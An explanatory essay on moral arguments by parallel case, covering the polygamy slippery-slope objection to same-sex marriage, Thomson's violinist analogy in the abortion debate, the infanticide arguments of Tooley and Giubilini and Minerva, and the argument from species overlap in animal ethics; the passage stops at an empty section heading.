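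The philosopher Corvino examines the claim that anyone who accepts homosexuality must also accept polygamy, incest and bestiality, which he shortens to "PIB". In 2003 Senator Rick Santorum said that a right to consensual sex at home would bring with it rights to bigamy, polygamy, incest and adultery. In an extract in Salon (2013), Corvino says he was interested in how unclear it is whether people who say this are making a prediction or a logical point. In 2005 he had found little evidence for the prediction, and he noted that the political theorist Hadley Arkes had expressly denied making one. So he treated the argument as logical: if homosexual relationships are permissible, PIB relationships are too; PIB relationships are not permissible; therefore homosexual relationships are not permissible.

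Most critics of the argument look for a difference between homosexuality and polygamy. The writer Andrew Sullivan argued that being gay is a deep part of a person, whereas polygamy is something people do. Jonathan Rauch, another advocate of same-sex marriage, said that gay people want to marry somebody they love, not anybody or everybody they love. A man who loves two women can still marry one of them, but a gay man under the old laws could not marry anyone he was likely to love. Corvino agrees, but thinks this does not answer opponents who believe homosexuality is wrong in itself, because they can admit that the prohibition is harder on gay people and say "Tough luck." A difference helps only if it bears on the opponent's reason for grouping the practices together.

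Corvino would therefore ask opponents what homosexuality has to do with polygamy, incest and bestiality (PIB). All three can be heterosexual, so it is unclear why accepting homosexuality should commit anyone to accepting them. He also thinks the first premise is too vague. Nobody believes that every same-sex relationship is permissible, since some are abusive, so the premise can plausibly mean only that if some same-sex relationships are permissible, some PIB relationships are too. That claim is less alarming, because the God of the Hebrew Bible apparently approved of some polygamous marriages.

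The Catholic philosopher John Finnis does connect homosexuality with polygamy, incest and bestiality (PIB). He thinks sex is good only within the union of husband and wife, in acts of a reproductive kind, and that all four lack this feature. But it is hard to see why an infertile couple's acts are of a reproductive kind if a gay couple's are not. Corvino adds that the theory does not explain what is wrong with polygamy, and a man with two wives could indeed have children with both.

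Roberts offered a connection too, by quoting the majority's reasons. Those reasons apply much more easily to polygamy than to bestiality, since an animal cannot choose to marry. Corvino's positive case for same-sex relationships is the more useful part of his reply to Roberts. He argues that they provide the same intimacy, stability and fulfilment as heterosexual relationships without children. Someone could make the same kind of case for polygamy, but it would need its own evidence. Corvino borrows a comparison from the legal scholar James Donovan: proving that oranges are healthy does not establish whether lawn grass is.

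### Macedo's evidence on polygamy

Nine days before the *Obergefell* ruling, the political theorist Stephen Macedo answered the question about plural marriage in *Same-Sex Marriage, Plural Marriage, and Constitutional Equality* (2015). He argues that modern marriage is a commitment between two equal spouses, and that same-sex couples fit this ideal well, while polygamy in practice undermines equality.

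About 85 per cent of the societies anthropologists have studied have treated polygamy as the preferred form of marriage for privileged men. Polygamy is nearly always polygyny, in which one man has several wives. Macedo reports that polygyny leaves more men unmarried and increases competition among them, which leads to more violence and risk-taking. He says polygamous households also have more conflict and violence. His fullest source is a 2011 decision in which the Supreme Court of British Columbia reviewed the evidence and upheld Canada's criminal ban on polygamy. He also notes that 36 African countries had ratified a protocol on women's rights that encourages monogamy.

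Even a few polygynists can reduce other men's chances of marrying. If 50 men in a town of 1,000 men and 1,000 women marry three wives each, 950 men and 850 women remain, so at least 100 men cannot find a wife. If 50 women also married three husbands each, 800 men and 800 women would remain and there would be no shortage, but Macedo says that marriages with several husbands are rare and fragile.

Rauch had tried to avoid depending on such facts. He argued that a liberal state should adopt only rules that would still work if everyone used them, and that there would not be enough women if every man took several wives. Corvino replies that if every man married another man, there would be no husbands for women. Rauch's principle therefore also counts against the same-sex marriages he wanted to defend. If Rauch instead considers what people are likely to do, he has to admit that few people in Western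 countries seem to want several spouses.

Macedo's reason can be reversed in a similar way, because monogamous marriage was also unequal for centuries. Kennedy's opinion in *Obergefell* quotes a Georgia law, still in force in 1971, that made the husband "the head of the family" and the wife "subject to him". Americans responded by changing the rules of marriage rather than abolishing it. A defender of plural marriage can ask for the same approach, with equal rights for every spouse and an easy way to leave. The philosopher Laurie Shrage argues along these lines in *Just Married*, Syndicate's symposium on Macedo's book, that plural marriage, like monogamy, has better and worse forms.

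Macedo could answer that polygyny leaves some men without wives however well the law treats the wives. The evidence of harm is much weaker for polyamory, in which several people form relationships on equal terms. Macedo says nobody has studied such groups systematically and they seem to be scattered and often short-lived. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that they do harm. Macedo does not want to prosecute adults who harm nobody, and he would give people in unusual households more legal protection without calling them married.

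Time's *Polygamy Is Not Next* proposes a practical difference between same-sex and plural marriage. A state could open marriage to same-sex couples without changing the rest of its marriage law, but it would need new rules for groups. If a man with three wives is unconscious and they disagree about his treatment, somebody has to decide which wife's opinion counts. This explains why a state might need time, or a separate legal status for groups. It is a weaker reason for refusing groups any recognition, since the law already handles business partnerships with many members.

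### Accepting plural marriage

The philosopher Elizabeth Brake accepts that the law should recognize plural relationships, so she does not need a relevant difference to exclude them. She argues that a state that stays neutral between people's ideas of a good life cannot reserve marriage for romantic couples. It should support caring relationships of all kinds, including friendships, and let people divide the rights of marriage among several others. Someone might give a sister the right to make medical decisions and a friend the right to inherit a pension.

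Roberts's questions are no objection to Brake, who has no reason to call their implication absurd. But Brake's position would worry a campaigner whose listeners support same-sex marriage and oppose polygamy. If they came to believe that they must accept both or reject both, some might reject same-sex marriage. Macedo's evidence gives these listeners a way to keep both opinions.

### Why courts ask for a limiting principle

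A limiting principle is a stated reason why a rule applies to the present case but not to others. Legislators often do without one, and can set the voting age at 18 without proving that 17-year-olds are different. But judges have to give reasons, which other courts must then apply to similar cases. A logical slippery slope can therefore become a causal one in court, because the next claimant will cite the last judgment. A judge who asks for a limiting principle wants to know what else a decision would commit the courts to.

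If nobody supplies a limiting principle, a judge may count that against the claim. Judge Jeffrey Sutton did so in November 2014, in the appeals court decision that *Obergefell* later reversed. Macedo quotes his argument that if it is irrational to limit marriage to a man and a woman, it must be irrational to limit it to two people. "Plaintiffs have no answer to this point," Sutton wrote, and he upheld the bans on same-sex marriage. A court can also rule without a limiting principle, as Kennedy did in *Obergefell*. His opinion decides the case of two people and leaves later judges to find any reason for stopping there.

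The Court could have found a relevant difference in Koppelman's argument. Bans on same-sex marriage classified people by sex, but a law against plural marriage does not. If Bob already has a wife, the law stops him from marrying anyone else, and it would do so whatever the sex of the three people. A state would therefore normally need only a rational basis for the law, which Macedo's evidence would probably supply. This answers Sutton, because a reason too weak to justify distinguishing by sex may still be strong enough to justify limiting the number of spouses. The answer would be less satisfying to three people who live together as equals. They could complain that the state was judging them by what usually happens in other plural marriages, but American law gives that complaint less weight when the distinction isn't based on sex or race.

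In 2022 Congress passed the Respect for Marriage Act, which requires states to recognize marriages from other states whatever the sex or race of the spouses, but does not cover marriages of more than two people. In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal that asked it to overrule *Obergefell*. No state began to license plural marriages in the ten years after *Obergefell*, which is evidence against the prediction that same-sex marriage would soon lead to polygamy. It does not answer Roberts's logical question of whether the reasoning for same-sex marriage also supports plural marriage.

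## The violinist and the newborn: parallel cases in the abortion debate

Roberts tested the majority's reasons on three people who might really ask a court to let them marry, but a critic can also invent the test case. In *A Defense of Abortion*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1971) used an invented story about a violinist. *Classic Pro‐Choice Thought Experiments and African Communitarianism* calls it the most cited hypothetical case in contemporary Anglo-American writing on abortion.

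You wake up in a hospital bed, back to back with a famous violinist who is unconscious. He has a fatal kidney disease, and only you have the right blood type to help him. The Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped you and plugged his circulation into yours, so that your kidneys clean his blood as well as your own. He will recover in nine months, but if you unplug yourself before then, he will die. The hospital's director regrets the kidnapping but says you have to stay, and would say the same if his recovery took nine years or the rest of your life.

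Thomson answers people who argue from the premise that a fetus is a person from conception. She thinks the premise is false, since a newly fertilized egg is no more a person than an acorn is an oak tree, but she grants it to see what follows.

| Step | The argument against abortion | The director's argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every person has a right to life. | Every person has a right to life. |
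| 2 | The fetus is a person. | The violinist is a person. |
| 3 | So the fetus has a right to life. | So the violinist has a right to life. |
| 4 | The mother has a right to decide what happens in and to her body. | You have a right to decide what happens in and to your body. |
| 5 | A person's right to life outweighs that right. | A person's right to life outweighs that right. |
| 6 | So nobody may kill the fetus, and the mother may not have an abortion. | So nobody may kill the violinist, and you may not unplug yourself. |

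Most readers find the director's conclusion outrageous. But the director's premises are at least as good as those of the argument against abortion, because nobody doubts that violinists are persons and the other premises are the same. Anyone who thinks you may unplug yourself has to find a mistake in the director's reasoning, and the argument against abortion will contain that mistake too.

Thomson thinks the mistake concerns what a right to life includes. If she were dying and only the touch of the actor Henry Fonda's cool hand could save her, she would still have no right to make him fly across the country to provide it. Similarly, the violinist needs your kidneys but has no right to them, because you never gave him one. Unplugging yourself would kill him, but not unjustly. She therefore suggests that a right to life is a right not to be killed unjustly. She admits that this definition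 risks circularity, but it shows that defenders of the argument in the table still have to establish that abortion is unjust.

She thinks you sometimes ought to let the violinist use your kidneys, for instance if he needed them for only an hour and this did you no harm. Refusing then would be callous and indecent, but still not unjust.

Like Ruth's answer to Alan, the refutation defeats one argument and leaves room for others. Many people go further and argue that because you may unplug yourself from the violinist, a woman who is pregnant as a result of rape may have an abortion. This is an argument by analogy, so it works only if the two situations are alike in everything that matters. For the refutation, the violinist's case only has to satisfy the abortion opponent's premises, which mention nothing except personhood, a right to life and a right over one's own body.

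### Arguments about arguments

Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, use the violinist to illustrate a general theory of analogy. They imagine two people, Bill and Sue, who disagree about abortion after rape. Each finds the other's points irrelevant, or thinks that they assume what they are supposed to prove. One of them can try to end this stand-off by presenting an argument on another subject, where they do agree, and claiming that the disputed argument has the same structure. An analogy is then an argument about arguments:

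1. Argument A has a structure that makes its premises support its conclusion in a certain way.
2. Argument B has the same structure.
3. So B's premises support its conclusion in the same way.
4. A and B are therefore both good arguments or both bad ones.

In simple cases the structure is a pattern from formal logic. If two arguments are both instances of modus ponens, nobody can consistently call one valid and the other invalid. The violinist's case has no such pattern, so Woods and Hudak describe it in general terms:

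1. The violinist came to depend on you without your consent.
2. The dependence may last nine months, nine years or forever.
3. It severely restricts your movement.
4. It is a serious invasion of your privacy.
5. It is socially disastrous, because it makes you a laughing stock.
6. It threatens your ability to support yourself.

They conclude that you may end the dependence. For the argument to apply to pregnancy, pregnancy would have to fit the same description, and they think it almost certainly doesn't. A pregnancy has a limited length, and they say it doesn't generally restrict a woman's movement severely, invade her privacy, threaten her income or bring social disaster. One could revise the description to fit both cases, but they doubt it would still justify unplugging the violinist.

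Some of these mismatches are questionable, since a woman can lose her job because of a pregnancy. More importantly, most of the six features seem unnecessary to the judgment that you may leave. If the violinist would recover in exactly nine months, a curtain gave you some privacy, nobody laughed, and the music lovers paid your wages, most people who thought you could leave in the original case would probably still think so. The description also omits the feature Thomson relies on, which is that the kidneys are yours and the violinist has no right to them.

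In an endnote, Woods and Hudak also suggest that the six features may not be sufficient. They imagine fifteen-year-old conjoined twins, one of whom depends on the other to stay alive. The attachment restricts their movement, may last a lifetime, rules out almost any job, exposes them to demeaning curiosity and leaves them no privacy. Yet most people would hesitate to say that the stronger twin may cut himself free.

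Thomson's article suggests why her defense of unplugging yourself from the violinist doesn't imply that the stronger of two conjoined twins may detach himself. She says that a mother and an unborn child are not like two tenants who have rented the same small house by mistake, because the mother owns the house. Conjoined twins are much more like the tenants, since neither had the body first.

Even if Woods and Hudak are right about all six features, they have only weakened the analogy between the violinist and pregnancy. None of these features appears in the premises of the argument in the table, so pointing out that pregnancy lacks them does not fix that argument. An opponent of abortion who thinks the features matter has to add them to the premises and defend a different argument.

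### Whether it is inconsistent to reject the parallel

Waller, in *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies*, also thinks that a moral analogy can show that someone is being inconsistent. His method is the one Ruth used to argue from Alan's vote to the tenants' vote. You believe you may unplug yourself from the violinist, perhaps because nobody has to sustain another person's life if they have done nothing to take on that duty. That principle also applies to a woman who is pregnant because of rape, so you have to accept that she may have an abortion. You could avoid this conclusion by denying that you may unplug yourself, or by finding a better principle that covers only the violinist.

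A principle may need revising before it can support this kind of argument. Waller discusses a case by the philosopher John Martin Fischer in which you are spending nine months alone in a remote cabin. A starving stranger knocks at the door after kidnappers have left him in the wilderness. You have plenty of food, and nobody else can help him. Most people think you have to take him in, although you did nothing to take on the duty. Waller therefore narrows the principle to say that nobody has to let another person use their body. The restriction does not seem ad hoc, because people distinguish between bodies and property in many other situations. For example, governments tax the rich to keep the poor alive, but they don't take spare kidneys from the healthy.

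Guarini (2001), in *On the Limits of the Woods-Hudak Reconstruction of Analogical Argument*, doubts that such repairs always come to an end. He tries to distinguish the violinist case from that of the conjoined twins by adding two features to the list. The first is that forcing people to stay connected would have grave social consequences, because anyone with a useful blood type might be forced into the same position. The second is that the person connected to the violinist would find it harder to adjust than twins who have been together since birth.

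Then he describes a case that fits the longer list but seems to deserve a different verdict. The violinist has saved his brother Jack's life several times and once gave him a kidney. Jack promises to help, signs a contract, collects a large fee and is connected to the violinist. As soon as he has the money he unplugs himself, and the doctors reconnect him by force. Meanwhile a mob, which wrongly believes the violinist is a murderer, will riot if Jack has to stay connected. Jack is connected against his will, and keeping him connected would have grave social consequences, but it is far from obvious that he may leave. One could add to the list a condition that the person has done nothing to create an obligation. But other obligations might override that one, and further obligations might override those.

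If nobody can complete the list, then a person who accepts one argument and rejects a similar one has not necessarily contradicted himself. Guarini concedes that he can't prove that complete lists are impossible. His best evidence comes from law. An American legal text on trade secrets states that an exact definition is impossible and gives six factors to consider, yet lawyers can still compare cases. Without a complete list, inconsistency is harder to prove, but someone who would unplug the violinist and forbid abortion after rape should still be able to explain what makes the difference.

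Guarini (2004), in *A Defence of Non-deductive Reconstructions of Analogical Arguments*, later objected to Waller's claim that an analogy reminds people of a principle they already hold. When he taught Thomson's article, some students at first rejected both abortion after rape and every principle that would allow it. The violinist analogy changed their minds about abortion, but some of them still refused to endorse any principle, so they can't have been remembering one. However, Liao (2024) points out in *The Distinctiveness Problem of Analogical Arguments* that people may commit themselves to a principle without having put it into words. The students' experience shows how the analogy persuaded them, but not whether a principle is needed to justify the step they took.

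In Guarini's other example, people can accept the argument without agreeing about either case. Black women sued General Motors for discriminating against them as Black women. A court dismissed the suit because the law listed race and sex separately, not in combination. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw pointed out that white men who sued for reverse discrimination were also combining race and sex, and no court had dismissed their suits for that reason. She argued that courts should treat the two kinds of suit alike, but did not say whether they should hear both or neither, so people who disagree about that can still accept her argument.

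### Reasons that have weight

Alhambra (2022), in *Argumentation by Analogy and Weighing of Reasons*, argues that Woods and Hudak's theory requires too much of an analogy. In Alhambra's example, a promise to go to the cinema is a reason to go. If a friend has an accident that evening, there is a stronger reason to go to the hospital, but the promise still counts for something. Similarly, two arguments may both give a real reason for their conclusions even though a stronger opposing reason defeats one of them. A person who accepts that the arguments are parallel can therefore consistently accept one conclusion and reject the other.

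Alhambra distinguishes two kinds of analogy. In a parity of reasons, someone claims that if one consideration counts in favour of a conclusion, a similar consideration counts in favour of a similar conclusion. In a parity of weighings, someone claims that if one consideration outweighs another in one case, their counterparts compare the same way in a second case. He puts the violinist in the second group. If your lack of consent, the threat to your livelihood and the public humiliation together outweigh the violinist's death, then by analogy the similar burdens of a pregnancy after rape outweigh the death of the fetus.

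This clarifies the dispute over Woods and Hudak's list. If pregnancy is less restrictive than nine months in a hospital bed, the case for ending it is somewhat weaker, but a single difference doesn't automatically defeat it. Opponents have to argue that the difference is large enough to change the conclusion.

Thomson agrees that the size of the burden affects what a decent person would do, which is why being asked for an hour differs from being asked for nine years. But she finds it shocking that a person's rights "should fade away and disappear" as they become harder to respect. If the violinist had a right to your kidneys for an hour, he would not lose it because he needed them for longer. In her view he has no such right in either case, so you have nothing to weigh against your right to refuse.

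### Three proposed differences

The most common reply to the violinist argument is that you were kidnapped, whereas most pregnant women chose to have sex. For this difference to be relevant, an opponent has to explain why taking a known risk gives someone else a right to your body. Thomson answers that a burglar who climbs through a window she opened to air the room has no right to stay, even though she knew that burglars existed. She then imagines seeds that drift through the air and grow into people if they take root in a carpet. She thinks a seed that gets through a defective screen has no right to the house, even though the owner could have lived with bare floors or sealed windows.

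Unlike the fetus, the burglar doesn't need the house to survive. A closer case may be a careless driver who hits a pedestrian, leaving the pedestrian in need of a kidney that only the driver can provide. Courts would make the driver pay damages but would not take his kidney. The driver also injured the pedestrian, whereas conception doesn't injure the fetus, which would not otherwise have existed. Still, some people will think the driver ought to give up the kidney, and Thomson allows that the unborn may have a right to the mother's body in some cases.

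Anyone who appeals to consent also gives up the original argument, which applied to every fetus, and needs another premise to show that abortion after rape is wrong. Thomson thinks it would sound unpleasant to say that people conceived through rape have less of a right to life, and she notes that opponents of abortion who argue from the right to life do not usually say so.

A second proposed difference is that abortion kills, whereas unplugging the violinist lets him die of his disease. Thomson herself describes the unplugging as killing. Even if it only lets him die, the opponent has to explain why the method matters so much when death is equally certain. If the method does matter, this difference counts against methods that kill the fetus inside the womb, and much less against removing the fetus intact and letting it die.

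Some opponents hold that directly killing an innocent person is always wrong. In reply, Thomson supposes that the strain on your kidneys will kill you within a month, but the director tells you to stay plugged in because unplugging yourself would be murder. Thomson thinks nothing could be more obviously false. The absolute rule also forbids an abortion even when the mother and the fetus will otherwise both die. A weaker rule, that we should let one person die rather than kill another, can avoid that result.

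Parenthood is a harder difference to dismiss. The violinist is a stranger, and people generally owe more to their children than to strangers. If he were your ten-year-old son, many people would think you ought to stay connected to him. Thomson replies that parents have a special responsibility for a child only if they have taken it on, as they do when they bring a baby home from the hospital. In her view, if they took reasonable precautions against having a child, the biological relationship alone does not create that responsibility.

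Thomson's opponent therefore has to explain how biology could create a duty that nobody accepted. The explanation would also have to cover a woman who conceived through rape, and it should clarify what a sperm donor owes to children he has never met. The law makes unwilling fathers support their children with money, but it does not make a father give his son a kidney. Parenthood may explain why leaving one's child would be worse than leaving a stranger, without showing that anyone may force a parent to stay.

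Thomson makes a similar comparison about the law in 1971, when no American state required a man to do even the minimum for a stranger in danger, but most required women to carry pregnancies to term. She says that opponents of abortion should campaign for laws requiring everybody to make large sacrifices for others, or "earn the charge that they are acting in bad faith". The bus drivers could not meet the same demand to apply their principle in other cases. An opponent who believes that parents have special duties could meet it more easily, by asking for laws that require fathers as well as mothers to use their bodies to save their children.

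### From the fetus to the newborn

Opponents of abortion can use a parallel case too, that of the newborn. Many people defend abortion by saying that a fetus lacks some ability that a right to life requires. If newborns also lack it, the same defence permits killing them. Most people are sure that killing newborns is wrong, so the defence seems to fail.

In *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), published in the same journal a year after Thomson's article, the philosopher Michael Tooley accepted the conclusion. He argued that a right to something normally depends on being able to want it. To want to go on living, in the sense that matters, a being needs a concept of itself as something that has experiences and continues through time. Tooley held that newborn babies have no such concept and therefore no right to life. He made exceptions for people who are asleep, or whose desires have been distorted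 by depression or indoctrination.

Tooley answered the objection that a baby will develop the concept later by imagining a chemical that would give a kitten a mind like a human adult's. He thought it would not be wrong to withhold the injection, and that killing an injected kitten before its mind had changed would be no worse than withholding it. He concluded that potential alone does not confer a right to life. As a practical limit, he suggested allowing infanticide for perhaps a week after birth.

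Tooley thought that people's horror at infanticide resembled a taboo and was no substitute for an argument. But self-interest cannot explain the horror, since no adult will be a newborn again. Most people are also far surer that killing babies is wrong than that a right to life requires a concept of oneself. Unless the argument for that requirement is very good, they have more reason to reject it than to accept infanticide.

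Forty years later, Giubilini and Minerva reached a conclusion like Tooley's in *After-birth abortion*. They argue that neither fetuses nor newborns have the moral status of actual persons, that their being potential persons makes no moral difference, and that adoption is not always best for the actual people involved. They conclude that killing a newborn should be permissible whenever abortion would be, even if the baby is healthy. *‘After-birth abortion’ and arguments from potential* describes their article as a controversial restatement of older arguments.

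One of Giubilini and Minerva's reasons is practical. Their figures from 18 European registries, quoted in Friberg-Fernros's *Clashes of consensus* (2017), show that prenatal tests found only 64 per cent of Down syndrome cases between 2005 and 2009. About 1,700 babies were born with the condition to parents who hadn't known. Some of those parents would have chosen an abortion, and Giubilini and Minerva think they should have had a similar choice after the birth.

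The New Statesman reported that the article horrified opponents of abortion but also gave them "a certain amount of glee". They could accept its reasoning up to the last step and then treat the conclusion as a refutation of the case for abortion, turning its modus ponens into a modus tollens. D'Agostino and Nerozzi do this in *After-birth abortion*, a reply on a Vatican website. They call the logic "beyond reproach", agree that philosophy can hardly distinguish a fetus from a newborn, and say that this is why many people oppose abortion.

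Rini (2013), in *Of course the baby should live*, separates two arguments that Giubilini and Minerva conflate. The first is that newborns have the same moral status as fetuses. The second gives independent grounds for denying that newborns are persons. The first cannot justify infanticide by itself, because we could treat fetuses and newborns alike by protecting both. So the case for infanticide has to rest on the second, which critics can reject without opposing abortion. *Yes, the baby should live* (2013), a pro-choice reply, argues that abortion can be permissible even if infanticide is not.

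### Defences of abortion that stop at birth

Whether a defence of abortion extends to newborns depends on what it says about the fetus or the pregnancy.

| Reason for permitting abortion | Does it permit killing a healthy newborn? | A harder case for it |
|---|---|---|
| The fetus has no concept of itself | Yes | A baby several months old |
| The fetus is not yet conscious | No | A very premature baby who has never been conscious |
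| The fetus cannot survive outside the womb | No | A conjoined twin who depends on the other |
| The fetus has not been born | No | A fetus on the day before birth |
| Nobody has to let another person use her body | No | A baby whom only one woman can feed |

Friberg-Fernros argues that defences of abortion based on consciousness and survival fail because they still permit infanticide in rare cases. He cites evidence that babies born before 25 weeks are probably not conscious at birth. A cautious defender could allow abortion only up to 20 weeks, before consciousness is possible. Friberg-Fernros answers that doctors could anaesthetize a fetus at that stage and keep it unconscious until after the birth, and the defence would then permit killing the baby. The survival defence would permit killing a conjoined twin who could not live alone, which he regards as a reductio of the view.

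These results count against the two defences as complete theories of who has a right to life, but they are much less damaging than the charge that anyone who accepts abortion must accept the killing of healthy babies. A defender might say that consciousness is only one source of a right to life, but this would be ad hoc unless she could name another source that a premature baby has and an early fetus lacks.

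Drawing the line at birth protects every newborn, but Friberg-Fernros objects that a right to life should not depend on where somebody is. He imagines a drug that can save either an embryo in a laboratory dish or a fetus about to be born. If being outside the womb is what counts, we should save the embryo. This example doesn't count against drawing the line at birth, since the embryo hasn't been born either. His general objection is better, because the baby itself changes very little during birth. But its relation to its mother does change, since she no longer has to keep it alive with her body.

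Thomson's defence is based on that change and doesn't deny that the fetus is a person. After the birth, someone else can care for the baby, so the mother doesn't have to kill it to stop supporting it with her body. Thomson adds that you may unplug yourself from the violinist, but if he miraculously survives, you may not "turn round and slit his throat".

Thomson's critics can still change Fischer's story to make it more like pregnancy. Suppose a woman alone in the cabin finds an abandoned newborn at the door. She is able to breastfeed, and the baby can eat nothing else. If nobody has to let another person use her body, the woman is allowed to let the baby starve. Thomson could call this refusal indecent, as she does when the violinist needs only an hour, but many people will think the baby has a stronger claim on the woman. If they are right, a person can sometimes owe another the use of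 her body without having agreed to it, and the dispute is again about how much she can owe.

Friberg-Fernros accepts that Thomson's defence does not extend to infanticide, but denies that it justifies most abortions after a diagnosis of Down syndrome. He imagines that you agree to stay with the violinist because you expect to benefit from knowing him. Three months later you learn that he will be a burden to you, and you unplug yourself. Friberg-Fernros concludes that you must be aiming at the violinist's death, since you were willing to put up with staying in bed until you learned this.

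This doesn't follow. People often accept a burden for something they expect to get, and stop when they no longer expect it. To find out what you are aiming at, we should ask whether you would still unplug yourself if the violinist were going to survive and somebody else would look after him. If you would, you don't need him to die. If you would unplug yourself only if he died, then part of your aim is his death, which Thomson agrees you have no right to secure.

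Thomson's and Tooley's defences of abortion would have different consequences if doctors could transfer a fetus to an artificial womb at any stage of pregnancy, as safely as they could perform an abortion. Under Thomson's argument, a woman would be entitled to end her pregnancy but not to insist that the fetus die. Under Tooley's, killing the fetus would still be permissible because it would have no concept of itself.

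## Animals and humans with similar capacities

Michael Tooley thought that newborn babies have no right to life because they have no concept of themselves. Few people agree with him about babies, but many reason in much the same way about animals. They say that people may eat animals or test drugs on them because animals can't reason, speak or tell right from wrong, but newborn babies can't do these things either.

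Suppose a researcher wants to try a painful treatment on dogs and says that this is permissible because dogs can't reason. A critic can reply:

1. If a dog's inability to reason makes it permissible to use the dog, then it is permissible to use any being that can't reason.
2. Babies can't reason, and neither can some adults with severe brain damage.
3. It would be wrong to use them.
4. So a dog's inability to reason doesn't make it permissible to use the dog.

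This is the argument from species overlap. Its older name is the argument from marginal cases, which has the obvious problem of calling some people marginal. Harlan Miller proposed replacing that name in 2002, as Jaquet (2024) notes in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*. The Greek philosopher Porphyry used a version of the argument in the third century, in a book urging a friend to give up meat. He observed that many people seem to live by their senses alone, and that others are crueller than wild beasts. He thought it absurd to say that we owe justice to all of them but none to the ox that pulls the plough.

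The researcher could cite a different capacity. Immanuel Kant, for example, required autonomy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* describes as the ability to stand back from one's desires and choose what to do. But babies lack autonomy too. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer gave a general reason to expect this problem. He argued that any characteristic found in all humans, such as the ability to feel pain, is also found in some animals, and that any characteristic found only in humans, such as the ability to solve hard mathematical problems, is missing in some humans.

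Singer agreed that capacities can matter. An adult who knew that researchers were kidnapping people for experiments would live in fear, and a dog would not. This is a good reason to use a dog rather than an ordinary adult, but it is an equally good reason to use a baby rather than an ordinary adult.

### The conditional version and the stronger one

Tanner (2011), in *The Argument from Marginal Cases*, concludes only that either humans who can't reason and animals are both morally considerable, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, or neither are. A person can accept this without deciding which is true. The stronger version of the argument adds that these humans have strong moral claims, and concludes that animals with similar capacities have them too.

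The American philosopher Tom Regan distinguished the two versions in 1979, and in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) he gave a theory supporting the stronger one. He held that every "subject of a life" has a right not to be treated as a mere resource. Such a being has beliefs, desires, memories, emotions and some sense of its own future, and its life can go well or badly for it. Regan thought that normal mammals more than a year old clearly qualify.

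The stronger version needs a theory of this kind because the four steps above only refute the researcher's reason, and he may have a better one. To show that the dog has a claim, a critic has to explain why using the baby would be wrong and then show that the explanation also applies to the dog. It does if using the baby is wrong because the baby would suffer, but not if it is wrong because the baby will one day be able to reason. Philosophers have therefore concentrated on people with severe and permanent intellectual disabilities, who will never be able to reason in the way the researcher has in mind.

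### Being human

The researcher might say that humans matter more simply because they are human. Jaquet calls this a direct defence of favouring our own species. An indirect defence appeals to something that usually goes with being human, such as reason. The argument from species overlap works only against indirect defences, because all humans belong to the human species.

Jaquet argues against direct defences with an image borrowed from the biologist Richard Dawkins. A man holds his father's hand, the father holds his own father's hand, and so on back to the ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees. Nobody can point to the first human in the line. Jaquet infers that species can't determine how much someone matters, since any cutoff would be arbitrary. This inference is too quick, because childhood also turns into adulthood gradually, yet it matters whether someone is an adult.

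His better argument is that species, like skin colour or sex, is a fact about someone's body, and such facts don't seem to matter in themselves. We owe women screening for ovarian cancer, but that is because of their interest in staying healthy. Someone who thinks species is different from skin colour and sex has to explain why, or the exception looks ad hoc.

In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that "it's a human being" is already a reason to help someone and needs no other reason behind it. Racists, he thought, seldom give just "he's white" as their reason, and instead make up stories about intelligence or character. Williams held that humans matter to humans. He did not claim that they matter more from the point of view of the universe, because he thought the universe has no point of view.

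Williams was right that explanations have to stop somewhere. But his contrast with racism concerns what people say, and a racist who stopped offering other reasons and said only "he's white" would have no better a case. We can also check the claim that suffering matters by asking what it is like to suffer, whichever group the sufferer belongs to, but we have no similar way to check the claim that being human matters.

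The meaning of "human" is also unclear here. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, discusses an example by the philosopher Travis Timmerman. Two human parents have a baby called Anomaly, whose DNA has mutated so much that geneticists would put her in a new species. She looks like any other baby, but her mind will never develop beyond that of an average dog. Timmerman expects people to think that Anomaly matters as much as any other baby, and to realize that they never really believed species mattered. Jaquet replies that they would insist that Anomaly is human. Jaquet is probably right, but then they aren't using "human" as a biologist would. They may mean something closer to "one of our children", which describes a relationship.

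### Belonging to a rational kind

Carl Cohen, a philosopher who defended animal experiments, wrote "I am a speciesist" in a medical journal. *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research* (Cohen, 1986) argues that rights exist only among beings who can make moral claims on one another, and that animals have no rights because they can't do this. Cohen knew that some people with brain damage can't do it either, but answered that the capacity for moral judgment is not a test to give each person. He wrote that "the issue is one of kind", arguing that humans are the kind of being that can make moral choices and that a disabled person remains a being of that kind.

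Nobis (2004), in *Carl Cohen's 'Kind' Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights*, replies that people don't normally gain a status from what others in their group can do. A student who fails every exam doesn't pass the course just because her classmates did. He also asks why species is the kind that counts. Dogs and adult humans both belong to the kind "sentient beings", and some sentient beings can make moral judgments, so by Cohen's reasoning dogs would have rights. Humans also belong to the kind "things on Earth", most of which can't make moral judgments, so by the same reasoning humans would have no rights.

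Cohen could answer that "things on Earth" is a silly category, whereas an animal's species explains a great deal about it. But a category can be useful to biologists without being morally important. He could also point out that people sometimes gain a status through a group. A baby, for example, has the protection of citizenship without doing anything that citizens do. But we can say why we extend that protection to babies, and Cohen has to give a reason for extending rights to all humans that wouldn't also extend them to dogs. He might say that a person who can't reason has suffered a misfortune and a dog hasn't. This could be a reason to give the person extra help, but it is an odd explanation of why researchers may not hurt her.

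Cohen's view also has trouble with exceptional animals. Suppose Tooley's imaginary kitten gets its injection and grows up able to think and argue like a human adult. It is still a cat, and cats are not a kind that can make moral judgments. Cohen would have to deny it rights or judge it by its own abilities. He could let individuals qualify through either their own abilities or their kind, but he would still need a reason for counting the kind.

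Cohen accepted that people have obligations to animals even if animals have no rights, and that animals "surely ought not to be made to suffer needlessly". Nobis thinks this alone makes nearly all use of animals for food, clothing and entertainment wrong, since people can live well without it. Cohen's defence of experiments therefore depends heavily on their medical benefits, which he thought so large that researchers should use more animals. He also called his critics inconsistent if they objected to killing animals in laboratories but went on eating them. That charge is fair, but a critic can answer it by giving up meat.

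### Having been able to be a person

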